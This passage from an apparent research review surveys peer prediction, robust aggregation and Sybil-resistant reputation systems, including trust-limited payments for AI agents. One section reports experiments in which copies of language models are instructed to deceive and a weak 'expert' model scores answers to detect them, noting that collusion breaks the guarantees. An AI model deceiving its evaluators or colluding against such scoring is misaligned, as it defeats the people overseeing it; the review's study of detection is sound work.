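| How witnesses report | Quadratic peer prediction | Multi-task rule |
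|---|---|---|
| All honestly | 0.565 | 0.18 |
| One always lies and the rest are honest (liar's payment) | 0.306 | −0.18 |
| All say "good" | 0.795 | 0 |
| All go by the seller's name | 0.795 | 0.50 |

Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every rule that relies only on witnesses' reports and needs no prior knowledge of how their observations are distributed. If careful observation takes effort, there are always circumstances in which all witnesses prefer to coordinate on a signal that is easier to observe. The operator can see that the reports agree but can't tell which signal they are based on.

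They recommend checking a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator and paying a flat amount for the rest. Suppose that observing a seller carefully costs a witness 0.03 and an inspector always finds the truth. When the operator checks a report, it applies the multi-task rule using the inspector's reports instead of Omar's, so an honest witness earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average and one who bases reports on names alone earns nothing. If the operator checks 10% of reports, the expected reward for honesty is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, just enough to cover the cost of observing.

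Suppose the operator pays for unchecked reports with the ordinary multi-task rule. If it checks a share p of reports, honest witnesses each earn 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03, while witnesses who all go by names earn 0.5(1 − p). Honest witnesses earn more only if the operator checks more than about 56% of reports. Adding peer prediction therefore increases the checking needed, because checks must now outweigh the reward for coordinating. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the peer-prediction rules they examined requires fewer checks than the flat payment. With flat payments, honesty is also each witness's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues report that this approach worked well when teachers used it for peer grading in a large class over three years.

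But spot checks require some access to ground truth. A marketplace can make test purchases, while an inspector may have no evidence against which to check a report about a private dealing, such as a donation.

### Colluding witnesses and lone victims

A minority of colluding witnesses can make honesty unprofitable. In the seller example, suppose some witnesses always say "good" about a friend and the operator doesn't adjust its payments. An honest witness who saw "bad" already expects an honest peer to say "good" with probability 0.32. Once colluders make up more than about 26% of witnesses, a randomly chosen peer is more likely than not to say "good", and an honest witness who knows this will earn more by also saying "good".

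Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each witness's peer at random after the reports are in, so that colluders can't arrange to be matched. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and calling in an outside expert. Random matching helps less if one party controls a large share of the accounts.

Peer prediction is also poorly suited to encounters that only one witness saw. The original method was designed for products, whose quality is the same for every buyer. Miller and colleagues warn that if a seller varies the quality of its service, buyers' experiences may no longer be correlated. Suppose a seller treats everyone well except one victim, who is sure that the next witness will say "good". The victim earns 0.075 for reporting the truth and 0.795 for hiding it. The system therefore pays the victim more to conceal selective cheating that other witnesses can't reveal. The seller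 also knows what happened but has an incentive to deny it.

When witnesses report in sequence and the operator compares each report with the next, the last witness has no incentive to be honest because no report follows. The witness before then loses the incentive too, and so on back to the first, just as cooperation fails in a repeated game with a known last round. Miller and colleagues solve this by comparing the last few witnesses' reports with one another and keeping those reports secret until all of them are in.

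### Witnesses who don't care about payment

Peer prediction gives a witness who only wants to do damage no incentive to be honest, but it might still keep the other witnesses honest. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies crowds in which most witnesses want to maximise their payments while a minority collude and report whatever they like.

Their system pays each witness for how much its reports reveal about other witnesses' reports. A witness that ignores what it saw earns zero. In the seller example, this measure is 0.18 for two honest witnesses. The simplest version compares each witness with another chosen at random. If a share α of witnesses is hostile, the proof shows only that the others can gain at most about 4α by lying, even when everyone reports on many actors. With 5% hostile witnesses, this limit is 0.20, more than honesty earns in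 the example, so the guarantee is useless in that case.

A better version uses a statistical method that can learn the usual relationship between two witnesses' reports even if some of the data are corrupt. As the number of actors grows, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero. But the proof requires that fewer than 1 in 900 witnesses be hostile and that the observations of any two honest witnesses be related in a similar way. In a version where actors have a true state that the operator wants to recover, the limit is at most 1 in 2,700. Schoenebeck and colleagues point out that a better learning method would automatically raise the first limit, so that figure reflects the methods available in 2021. Their system doesn't identify or punish the hostile witnesses, which they leave to future work.

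Much stronger results are possible when someone can check some of the items. In Steinhardt and colleagues' *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), a manager who checks a small number can pick out most of the good ones despite hostile raters. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of raters.

### Language models

The original method needs a forecast for every possible report, which is impractical when reports are written in ordinary language. A language model can supply the forecast because it assigns probabilities to text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to score written reviews.

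Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to the answers of language models themselves. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert reads earns

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

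An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what other participants wrote. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the participants.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of a model of that size, one of which was told to deceive, and used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

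Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest copy of a model from one told to deceive. The results varied considerably with the choice of expert.

| Expert | Participants | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53% |
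| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |

Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the answer itself, so another participant's answer barely changes its forecast, while a weak expert relies on that answer and is misled if it is false. But the last row shows that a smaller expert isn't reliably better, so an operator would need some questions with known answers to choose an expert. Results also varied by subject. Average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical subjects, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

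A 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive participants lower than honest ones when one of the four participants was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert still scored the honest participants higher when two were deceptive, but gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover models that deceive on their own and don't extend to collusion.

These experiments tested answers to exam-style questions, where every participant sees the same problem, whereas agents reporting on one another's conduct would often have seen different encounters. The deceptive participants were also mostly following instructions to deceive, so the experiments measured how well the score detects deception, but not whether an agent that stood to gain from deceiving would report honestly to get a higher score.

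*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which examines the use of language-model agents in economic theory, describes a method for automated design that produced a proposal to use peer prediction to obtain honest grades. The method's own reviewing stage rejected the proposal because the score didn't depend on what the grader had observed, so a grader could do at least as well by giving the same grade every time.

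## Theory: combining reports when witnesses may be fake or colluding

Payments can't keep every witness honest, so an audience often has to judge from a mix of true and false reports. The simplest methods treat all witnesses alike, and how many liars they can withstand depends on how they combine the reports.

### Means, medians and votes

Suppose nine honest witnesses report how many days late an agent paid them: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean and the median are both 2. If a tenth witness falsely reports 1,000 days, the mean jumps to about 102 and the median stays at 2. With eight such liars the median rises to 4, which is still a figure an honest witness gave, but with nine the median is 502.

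An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to a mean, however many good values there are, while a median withstands bad values as long as they make up less than half the data.

A fixed rating scale limits how far false reports can move the mean. If honest witnesses give a seller 4.5 stars on average and a tenth of all witnesses falsely give it one star, the mean falls only to 4.15, though that may still put the seller below a rival.

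When witnesses report only whether an actor cooperated or defected, taking the median is the same as taking a majority vote. Because honest witnesses make mistakes, liars can swing the vote even if they are less than half of the witnesses. If honest witnesses are right 80% of the time and liars always vote the wrong way, a large group reaches the right answer only if liars make up less than 37.5% of it. If honest witnesses are right 75% of the time, the limit is a third.

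### Many accusations from one source

Votes are also less informative when one party casts several of them. In the earlier case where 20% of actors defect and 30% of witnesses accuse everyone, one accusation raises the probability of guilt to 0.45. A second raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3²), or 0.74, if the witnesses are independent. If one party controls both accounts, the second accusation adds no information, because whoever sent the first would also have sent the second.

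An audience often can't tell which of these is true. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that one party controls all the accounts.

| Accusations | Guilt if witnesses are independent | Guilt if one party controls them all | Guilt if there is a 10% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

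More accusations could never raise the last figure above 0.89. At that point the audience would learn more by checking whether two of the accusers are separate than by hearing from a hundred new ones. Separate witnesses who have agreed on a story cause the same problem as accounts with a common owner.

### Weighing witnesses by their records

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a widely used formula for turning a record into a score. If an agent has r good reports and s bad ones, the estimated probability that it will behave well next time is

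(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This score is the average of a beta distribution, which describes what the audience should believe if it started by considering every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent with no record scores 0.5. Eight good reports and no bad ones give a score of 0.9, and two additional bad reports lower it to 0.75.

The formula treats every report as a genuine, independent observation. An agent that has cheated eight partners and pleased none should score 0.1, but 72 fake good reports would raise its score to 0.89.

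TRAVOS, a method that researchers at the University of Southampton published in 2006, deals with this by discounting each witness's reports according to its past accuracy. The audience uses its own dealings with actors about whom the witness gave similar reports to estimate the probability that a new report is accurate. The lower this probability, the closer the audience moves the report towards complete ignorance, and at zero the report counts for nothing. If a witness reports eight good dealings with an actor and no bad ones, and the estimated probability is one half, the report counts for about as much as 2.4 good dealings and 0.5 bad ones from a perfectly reliable source.

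This keeps a witness's reliability separate from its behaviour as a partner, and it works against a witness that lies at a steady rate. It works less well against one that builds up credibility before lying, like the hostile informant in Sobel's model. Suppose the audience also applies the beta formula to witnesses. A witness with 48 correct reports about trivial purchases scores 49/50, or 0.98. If it then lies about a deal worth a thousand times as much as any of them, its score falls only to 49/51, or 0.96, and it can do the same again.

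The audience could weight each report by the value of the deal. The witness would then have 48 units of accurate reports against 1,000 units of false ones, and its score would fall to about 0.05. But the score would fall only after the lie had caused damage, and penalties that escalate with each false report have the same drawback. To prevent the damage, the audience has to limit the witness's influence on a decision before acting on the report.

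### Hostile majorities

Discounting witnesses by their past accuracy works only if somebody eventually finds out what happened. Some methods avoid this requirement by discounting witnesses who disagree with most of the others, which is reasonable as long as most witnesses are honest.

Without some information about which witnesses are honest, no analysis of the reports can show which sellers are good. Suppose sellers A and B are good and sellers C and D are bad. A hundred honest witnesses praise A and B and criticise C and D. A hundred hostile witnesses do the opposite, but copy the honest group in every other respect, including how often its members make mistakes. The operator would see the same reports if C and D were the good sellers and the second group were the honest one, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. If the hostile group is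 larger, a rule that follows the majority will reliably choose the wrong sellers.

Steinhardt and his colleagues use this argument to explain why an operator must add some ratings of its own once honest raters may be fewer than half. Those ratings break the symmetry. The audience's own experience can also break it, as can a few witnesses the audience has some outside reason to trust.

The operator may need very little of this outside information. Suppose its own inspections of sellers are right 80% of the time. If it inspects nine sellers and sides with whichever group agrees with most of its findings, it will choose the honest group 98% of the time. This holds whether the market has a hundred sellers or a million, because the operator is only choosing between two groups.

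Steinhardt and his colleagues proved a much more general version. If a share α of raters is reliable, those raters should form a large group that roughly agrees on which items are best. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so if a fifth of raters are reliable, the operator has at most five groups to choose from. The result holds even if hostile raters collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave.

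Finding the groups is the difficult part, because two raters in a large market have almost never rated the same item. The method fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table in which many rows are similar. It also gives every rater the same number of endorsements. Otherwise, in a market where only 10% of items are good, a spammer who praised half of all items at random would have more influence than an honest rater who praised a tenth.

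Let β be the share of items that the operator wants to select as the best, and let ε be the loss in average quality that it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a slowly growing logarithm, the method needs

- 1/(βε²) audits by the operator, and
- 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater.

If the operator halves ε, it needs about four times as many audits, and each rater must supply 16 times as many ratings. If the reliable share halves, the number of audits barely changes, but each rater must supply eight times as many ratings. The proof gives only these growth rates, not the actual numbers an operator would need, though the number of audits is close to the minimum for any method.

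Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in a marketplace. The operator must assign items to raters at random, but real witnesses choose their partners, and hostile ones would choose their targets. Honest raters' mistakes must also be independent. Another condition is easier to meet and probably good practice anyway. The operator must make its own ratings after the others have submitted theirs, so that hostile raters can't tailor their reports to the audits.

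### Making witnesses earn their influence

Audits can identify an honest group, but a witness in good standing can still use its credibility to tell one valuable lie. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, summarises a method they published in 2007 that limits in advance the damage such a lie can do.

The Influence Limiter is designed for systems that predict how much a particular user will like an item, but the same idea could apply to predicting whether a seller will deliver. Ratings arrive one at a time, and the system records how far each one moves the prediction. When the user later rates the item, raters gain credit if they made the prediction more accurate and lose credit if they made it less accurate. The damage a rater can do with its next rating is limited to the credit it has earned so far plus a small starting allowance.

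A rater who only repeats what the system already predicted gains no influence, so a rater can no longer build up much influence through a long run of easy reports. To mislead a user badly, a rater must first have helped that user nearly as much as the misleading reports harm them. Raters who want the most influence do best by reporting honestly.

To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, an operator gives each new account an allowance of c/n. With c = 1 and n = 100, the allowance is 0.01. This works without payments, whatever share of raters is honest. Reports are checked against the user's own later experience.

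However, the system also ignores much of what honest newcomers know. Suppose an accurate rater's credit grows by half with every rating, and its ratings count in full once its credit reaches 1. A rater that starts with a credit of 0.01 needs about 11 ratings to get there. If the operator wants the same protection against 10,000 fake accounts, the rater must start at 0.0001 and needs about 23. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c).

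In 2008 they proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. An attacker can create accounts that guess at random. The operator needs many ratings to distinguish a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser, and must restrict both until it has them. If an attacker can create an unlimited number of accounts, any system that keeps the damage within a fixed limit must discard all the information from honest raters.

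The guarantee covers only the immediate error each rating causes, not later errors that arise because the rating changed how the system treated other ratings. It also measures prediction errors, so a lie about a very expensive deal would still be profitable unless the operator weighted errors by what was at stake.

False accusations can also be hard to detect, because an audience that believes one will avoid the actor and may never discover that it was false. The witness then loses no credit, and an honest accuser gains none for the same reason. Resnick and Sami mention this kind of selection bias as a problem for future work. An audience could test its witnesses by dealing with a few accused actors anyway, though some of those actors will cheat it.

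*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for a setting much like the donation game, in which players can do one another favours but can hardly tell when someone has done one. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and this guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Because the limit is per user, the total damage an attacker can do still depends on how many users they can pretend to be.

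### Trust that spreads from a few seeds

Where anyone can open an account, one party can easily create many and present them as independent. These accounts, called Sybil identities, let a single attacker outnumber the honest witnesses. A natural response is to give an account weight only if trusted accounts vouch for it.

EigenTrust, published in 2003, applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where attackers were distributing files that were fake or didn't work. Each member divides its trust among the members who have sent it good files. A member's overall score is the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own scores. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, calculate the scores by repeating

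new score of k = (1 − a) × (sum over all j of j's score × the share of its trust that j gives k) + a × pₖ

until they stop changing. Here pₖ is k's share of a fixed amount of trust reserved for a few members, such as the network's designers, whom everyone trusts from the start.

One can picture a walker who moves from member to member, following each member's recommendations, and who jumps back to a trusted seed with probability a at every step. A member's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Suppose a = 0.2, honest members give attackers 5% of their trust by mistake, and attackers recommend only one another. The attackers' combined score is then

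(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 17%,

whether they have two accounts or two million. If the walker never jumped back, it would eventually enter the attackers' group and stay there, giving them all the trust in the network. If it jumped to a random account instead of a seed, attackers with 90% of the accounts would get about 92%.

The seeds therefore stop the attackers from gaining through numbers alone, but the attackers still gain by recommending one another. If they had recommended honest members instead, they would have scored about 4%.

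In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and worked together, about 87% of downloads were fake or faulty without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining failures came from honest members' mistakes. In a network with 53 good members and 20 malicious ones, the attackers did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Kamvar and colleagues point out that this strategy forces attackers to distribute many good files too.

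In another of their scenarios, some attackers act as spies, who send only good files and use the trust they earn to recommend other attackers who send only bad ones. The spies exploit a deeper weakness in EigenTrust, its assumption that members who supply good files are also likely to be honest about others.

### Why some agents must count for more than others

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a better formula couldn't replace EigenTrust's seeds. They considered symmetric rules, under which, as the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains, reputations don't change if the agents are relabelled. Such a rule depends only on who rated whom and how, and gives no agent a special position.

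An attacker can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the whole network, creating one fake account for each real agent and having the fake accounts rate one another exactly as the real agents did. One fake account is then in the same position as the most respected real agent, so the rule has to give both the same score. This is the mirror-image attack with accounts in place of witnesses.

One way to address this is to replace the single public score with a measure of trust from each agent's own point of view. Every agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each agent it knows. One agent's trust in another is then the largest amount that could flow from the first to the second if each limit were the capacity of a pipe. An attacker can set any limits it likes between its own accounts, but an honest agent's trust in any of those accounts can't exceed the total of the limits that honest agents have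 set on their trust in them.

Under this rule, no fake account can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) show that the attacker can still profit from fake accounts. An attacker that has earned a trust of 10 can create 100 accounts and connect itself to each with a pipe of size 10, which gives each account a score of 10. If honest agents will do 10 units of work for anyone with that score, the attacker can collect 1,000 units for the same original contribution. Stannat and colleagues therefore judge a rule by how much all of an attacker's identities gain together, compared with what they have contributed.

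### Payments that use up trust

The attack fails if trust used on one account is no longer available to the others. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents that choose and pay for services without human review. Its protocol runs on a blockchain and approves a payment only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller. It builds on Bazaar, an earlier design for online marketplaces, and is meant for open markets such as those built on ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents. Researchers have found that the registry's ratings are cheap to manipulate.

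In their example, A and C are honest, and each has a link of capacity 10 to an attacker, B. B creates four more accounts and connects them with links of capacity 1,000. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these accounts has to use one of the two links that lead to B, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time, however many accounts B creates.

Suppose A pays 6 to one of the fake accounts through its own link. The protocol transfers the money and reserves 6 units of the link's capacity, leaving 4 for other payments. What happens next depends on A's feedback:

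- If A complains, the 6 units are gone for good, and the link has a capacity of 4.
- If A gives neutral feedback or none before the deadline, the link goes back to 10.
- If A is satisfied, the link goes back to 10, and A also gets a new direct link of capacity 6 to the account it paid.

Once A and C have lost 20 and complained each time, the attacker can take nothing more from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with up to 10,000 fake accounts on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on an artificial one. The amount at risk stayed the same however many fake accounts there were, but under two simple policies based on public ratings it rose in proportion to their number.

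The limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If B provides a genuine service worth 10 to A, A's link grows to 20, and the total at risk rises to 30. B can therefore still earn trust in order to abuse it, but it must first deliver something of value. Buyers who discover a fraud only after the deadline are worse off, because their links recover and B can cheat them again.

New sellers need someone to trust them first, so the protocol relies on agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives a link of the same value from a TrustRoot, if the TrustRoot's budget allows. A seller who joins only to steal therefore can't take more through the link than it paid for it. The result depends on choosing the TrustRoots well, just as EigenTrust depends on its seeds.

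The protocol's fees are modest. When buyer and seller are directly linked, a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at the prices Zhang and colleagues use, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. Their figures imply that a payment split over eight separate routes of eight links each would cost about $0.70 to $3.40. Direct links should be common, since 87% of the transfers in their Ethereum data were between pairs who had dealt with each other before.

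Refusing honest payments may be a more serious problem. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 links. For 44% of the payments that Zhang and colleagues tried, no combination of routes had enough capacity. Limits on the length and number of routes blocked other payments. Only 13% of payments went through when each could use one route of at most two links, compared with 50% when each could use up to eight routes of up to ten links. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through under the looser limits.

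### Buyers who complain falsely

The rule that protects honest buyers from dishonest sellers also lets dishonest buyers damage the network with false reports. A complaint destroys capacity on every link along the payment's route, including links between honest agents who had no part in the deal.

The buyer first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback. It can then send another payment through that link and complain, but this also uses up the link. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most six links, each dollar the buyer has paid to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of capacity between honest agents. A more careful count lowers this bound to $4.

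Longer routes let more honest payments through, but they also let each false complaint do more harm. In an artificial network with routes of 16 links, the attack destroyed the full $15 that the simpler calculation allows. On the Ethereum network, the average amount destroyed peaked at $3.60 with routes of up to eight links, because some links had too little capacity for the attacker to destroy more.

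These figures include what the attacker pays but not what it gets in return. The attacker may want the services it buys, and the link stays even if a seller gives a refund. A buyer can also block honest payments without complaining, by reserving capacity until the deadline and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

### What honest newcomers pay

Influence limits, EigenTrust and AgentValve all put newcomers at a disadvantage, because a newcomer may be an old offender with a new name. In EigenTrust, new members start with a score of zero, so Kamvar and colleagues set aside a 10% chance of downloading from members with that score, who could not otherwise earn trust.

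Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much of this loss is unavoidable. In their model, agents meet in random pairs. Both gain 1 if they cooperate and nothing if they both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and its partner loses 1. A share x of agents leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see an accurate record of what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

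If names were permanent, agents could shun defectors and cooperate with everyone else, but when agents can freely change names, a defector can return as a newcomer. In theory, the whole group could deter this by refusing to cooperate ever again after a single defection, but one mistake or one malicious agent would end all cooperation.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer cooperates with established agents, who defect against it some of the time. An established agent then has little to gain by cheating and changing its name, because it would have to pay its dues again. The average payoff per round is close to

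1 − x/(2 − x),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of agents leave each round, the group loses about 5% of what it could have had, and if a quarter leave, it loses about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. Starting newcomers on small deals does worse, because the value of the larger deals is lost to both sides, whereas dues at least go to somebody.

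An entry fee can replace the dues without loss if everyone can afford it equally well. But suppose a dollar matters a hundred times less to rich agents than to poor ones. A fee large enough to stop a rich agent from defecting for a gain of 1 would then be a loss of about 100 to a poor agent. A poor agent that expects to stay for ten rounds can earn only about 10, so it won't join.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to let each person get only one certified name in a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the name without seeing it, like someone signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary then knows that the person has received a name but not which one. Agents with certified names no longer need to pay dues, since they can't be former offenders under new names, and others treat agents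 who choose to go without one with suspicion. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to trace each application to the person or company behind it. Otherwise, an owner could get a certificate for every copy of its software and again have as many names as it liked.

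## Simulations of evolving populations with dishonest gossip

In evolutionary simulations, agents follow fixed rules for how to treat others, what to report and sometimes whom to believe, whereas game theorists usually ask what a witness would report if it worked out its best choice. Rules that earn agents more become more common, because successful agents have more offspring or because others copy them. Random mutations reintroduce rules that have died out. The modeller then looks at which combinations of rules survive.

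Suppose half of a population is helpful, and each helpful member earns 4 while each of the others earns 3. If the number of offspring is proportional to earnings, the helpful share rises to 57% in the next generation. But if honest and lying witnesses earn the same, their shares change only by chance. Biologists call this drift, and in a small population it can make a rare rule universal.

### Lies that earn nothing

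In Sugaya and Wolitzky's equilibrium, witnesses told the truth even though they earned the same whatever they reported. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) examined whether such honesty survives in an evolving population. It adapted a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in which each agent keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. At first, most donors help recipients they consider good and refuse or punish those they consider bad. Between games, agents ask one another about third parties and adopt the answers they hear.

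Witnesses in the 2009 model make only honest mistakes, which enough conversation corrects. Számadó and colleagues estimate that if one agent in a group of 100 has the wrong opinion of someone, the correct opinion takes over after an average of about 67 exchanges.

They then added three dishonest ways of reporting: calling everyone good, calling everyone bad, and reporting the opposite of what the witness believed. At the start, 80% of the 100 agents were honest and 80% followed a cooperative rule. Helping cost 1, and the benefit ranged from 1 to 5. Cooperation counted as collapsed once the original cooperative rule had died out and the cooperation level was below 5%.

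The four norms tested all approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing or punishing one. They differ in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. The last two columns give the number of runs, out of 1,700 for each norm, in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses or punishes a bad recipient | Survived, starting 80% honest and cooperative | Survived, starting 90% honest and cooperative |
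|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 96 | 107 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 89 | 105 |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0 | 0 |

Even under the best norm, cooperation survived in only about 6% of runs. A larger benefit delayed the collapse under simple standing and shunning but made little difference under scoring. Harsher punishment raised the number of runs in which cooperation survived under shunning to only 120.

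A simple example shows how liars destroy agreement. Suppose 80% of agents say that Mara is good, and 20% of agents reverse whatever they hear. If every agent asks one other agent about Mara, 68% will then call her good. The figure falls to 61% after a second round and 56% after a third. It approaches one half whatever Mara did, because honest witnesses also pass on the lies they hear.

Under stern judging, a lie about Mara also damages other agents' reputations. Anyone who wrongly believes she is bad will condemn donors who help her and approve of those who refuse.

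At the end of the runs, the four ways of reporting appeared in seemingly random proportions. Agents gained and lost nothing by reporting, so selection did not favour honest witnesses. Drift eventually produced enough liars to make reputations useless, and defectors then took over. This is good evidence that indirect reciprocity does not produce honest gossip by itself. It is weaker evidence about real communities, because agents in the model believe every witness equally and liars never lose credibility.

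### How the choice of lies affects the result

How much damage drift does depends on which lies the modeller allows. As a rough illustration, suppose that all permitted ways of reporting are equally common and that each report passes through only one witness. Suppose also that agents can repair their standing, so cooperation requires (q − f)b > c, as in Glynatsi and colleagues' analysis.

| Permitted ways of reporting | Detection rate q | False accusation rate f | Benefit needed if helping costs 1 |
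|---|---|---|---|
| Honest only | 1 | 0 | more than 1 |
| Honest, or call everyone good | 0.5 | 0 | more than 2 |
| Honest, or call everyone bad | 1 | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| Honest, or reverse everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | no benefit is enough |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.5 | no benefit is enough |

A modeller who allowed only false praise might therefore conclude that cooperation can survive a great deal of lying. That conclusion would also depend on how often agents repeat reports, because a witness who calls everyone good turns every bad report they pass on into a good one, and no witness in that version changes it back.

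*Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) models a different kind of lie, in which defectors claim to be cooperative. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each of the 39 strategies combines a rule for playing with rules for starting and spreading rumours.

Agents who cooperate and warn others about defectors can keep these liars out, even though the same two agents seldom meet twice. But if correct rumours are rare and false ones spread quickly, the liars invade. More cautious agents, who pass on rumours only from those who have cooperated with them, resist the liars even then, while cooperators who rely only on their own experience do not.

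The cautious rule works because every liar in this model is also a defector, so an agent that cooperates is a trustworthy source. In Számadó and colleagues' model, generosity and honesty evolve separately, so a generous partner may well be a liar. Using one score for both qualities is dangerous there because agents following the rule would listen to generous liars. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) cites Nakamaru and Seki (2016) among the studies in which dishonest gossip could do better than honest gossip under some conditions, though it tended to undermine cooperation.

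### Asking for a second opinion

An agent might protect itself by comparing several witnesses' reports. Számadó and colleagues doubt that this would work in standard models of indirect reciprocity, because these assume large populations in which the same two agents rarely meet again. An agent that caught a liar would also have to convince others, who would have no more reason to believe the accuser than the accused.

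*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) tested cross-checking with 234 students in Budapest instead of simulated agents. The students played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, sent one another happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and rated how much they trusted each player. Students earned more if their average rating was higher than those of five assigned rivals and less if it was lower, which gave them a reason to make their rivals look bad.

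In one condition, students could ask for a second opinion about the same player. In another, they could reply to a message, which Samu and Takács used as a simple form of social bonding. Neither option increased cooperation. Students cooperated 41.8% of the time in the control condition, 40.3% with replies and 30.9% with second opinions.

Letting recipients cross-check messages with someone else did stop students from sending especially negative messages about rivals, as intended, but only when little money depended on relative reputation. Students in the cross-checking condition were also less willing to praise players with good reputations, and they often received contradictory reports, which may explain why they trusted one another less. The 11-point drop in cooperation is a rough estimate because each combination of conditions had only two sessions.

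Reputations remained useful despite the hostile messages. In every condition, students who had cooperated more often in the past received more cooperation from others.

### How much gossip a group needs

Gossip can help a group by reducing disagreement about who is good, even if it makes nobody's opinion more accurate. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad. Carol thinks Bob is good, so she condemns Ann, and someone who trusts Carol's judgment may then refuse to help Ann. Kawakatsu and colleagues studied how much gossip it takes to keep such disagreements from destroying cooperation.

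In this model, agents first judge one another privately and then gossip for a number of rounds. In each round, every agent asks a random peer about each member of the group and adopts the peer's opinion. In a group of 100, each round removes about 1% of the remaining disagreement. Agents later imitate those who earn more.

Under stern judging without gossip, defectors always take over, however large the benefit of cooperation. With gossip, a population that helps only agents in good standing can keep defectors out if the number of rounds, divided by the size of the group, exceeds

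ln{[2 − r / (r − 1/(2(1 − u)))] × r / (r − r*)}.

Here r is b/c, u is the chance of misjudging an act, and r* is the smallest benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation would be stable if everyone always agreed. If v is the chance that an agent fails to help when it means to, r* is 1/[(1 − 2u)(1 − v)]. With both error rates at 2%, the formula gives these results for a group of 100:

| Benefit divided by cost | Rounds of gossip needed |
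|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 12 |

Twelve rounds remove only about 11% of the disagreement, so a group with much to gain from cooperation doesn't need to agree on everything. Agents could get the same result if each consulted a single common source about a third of the time.

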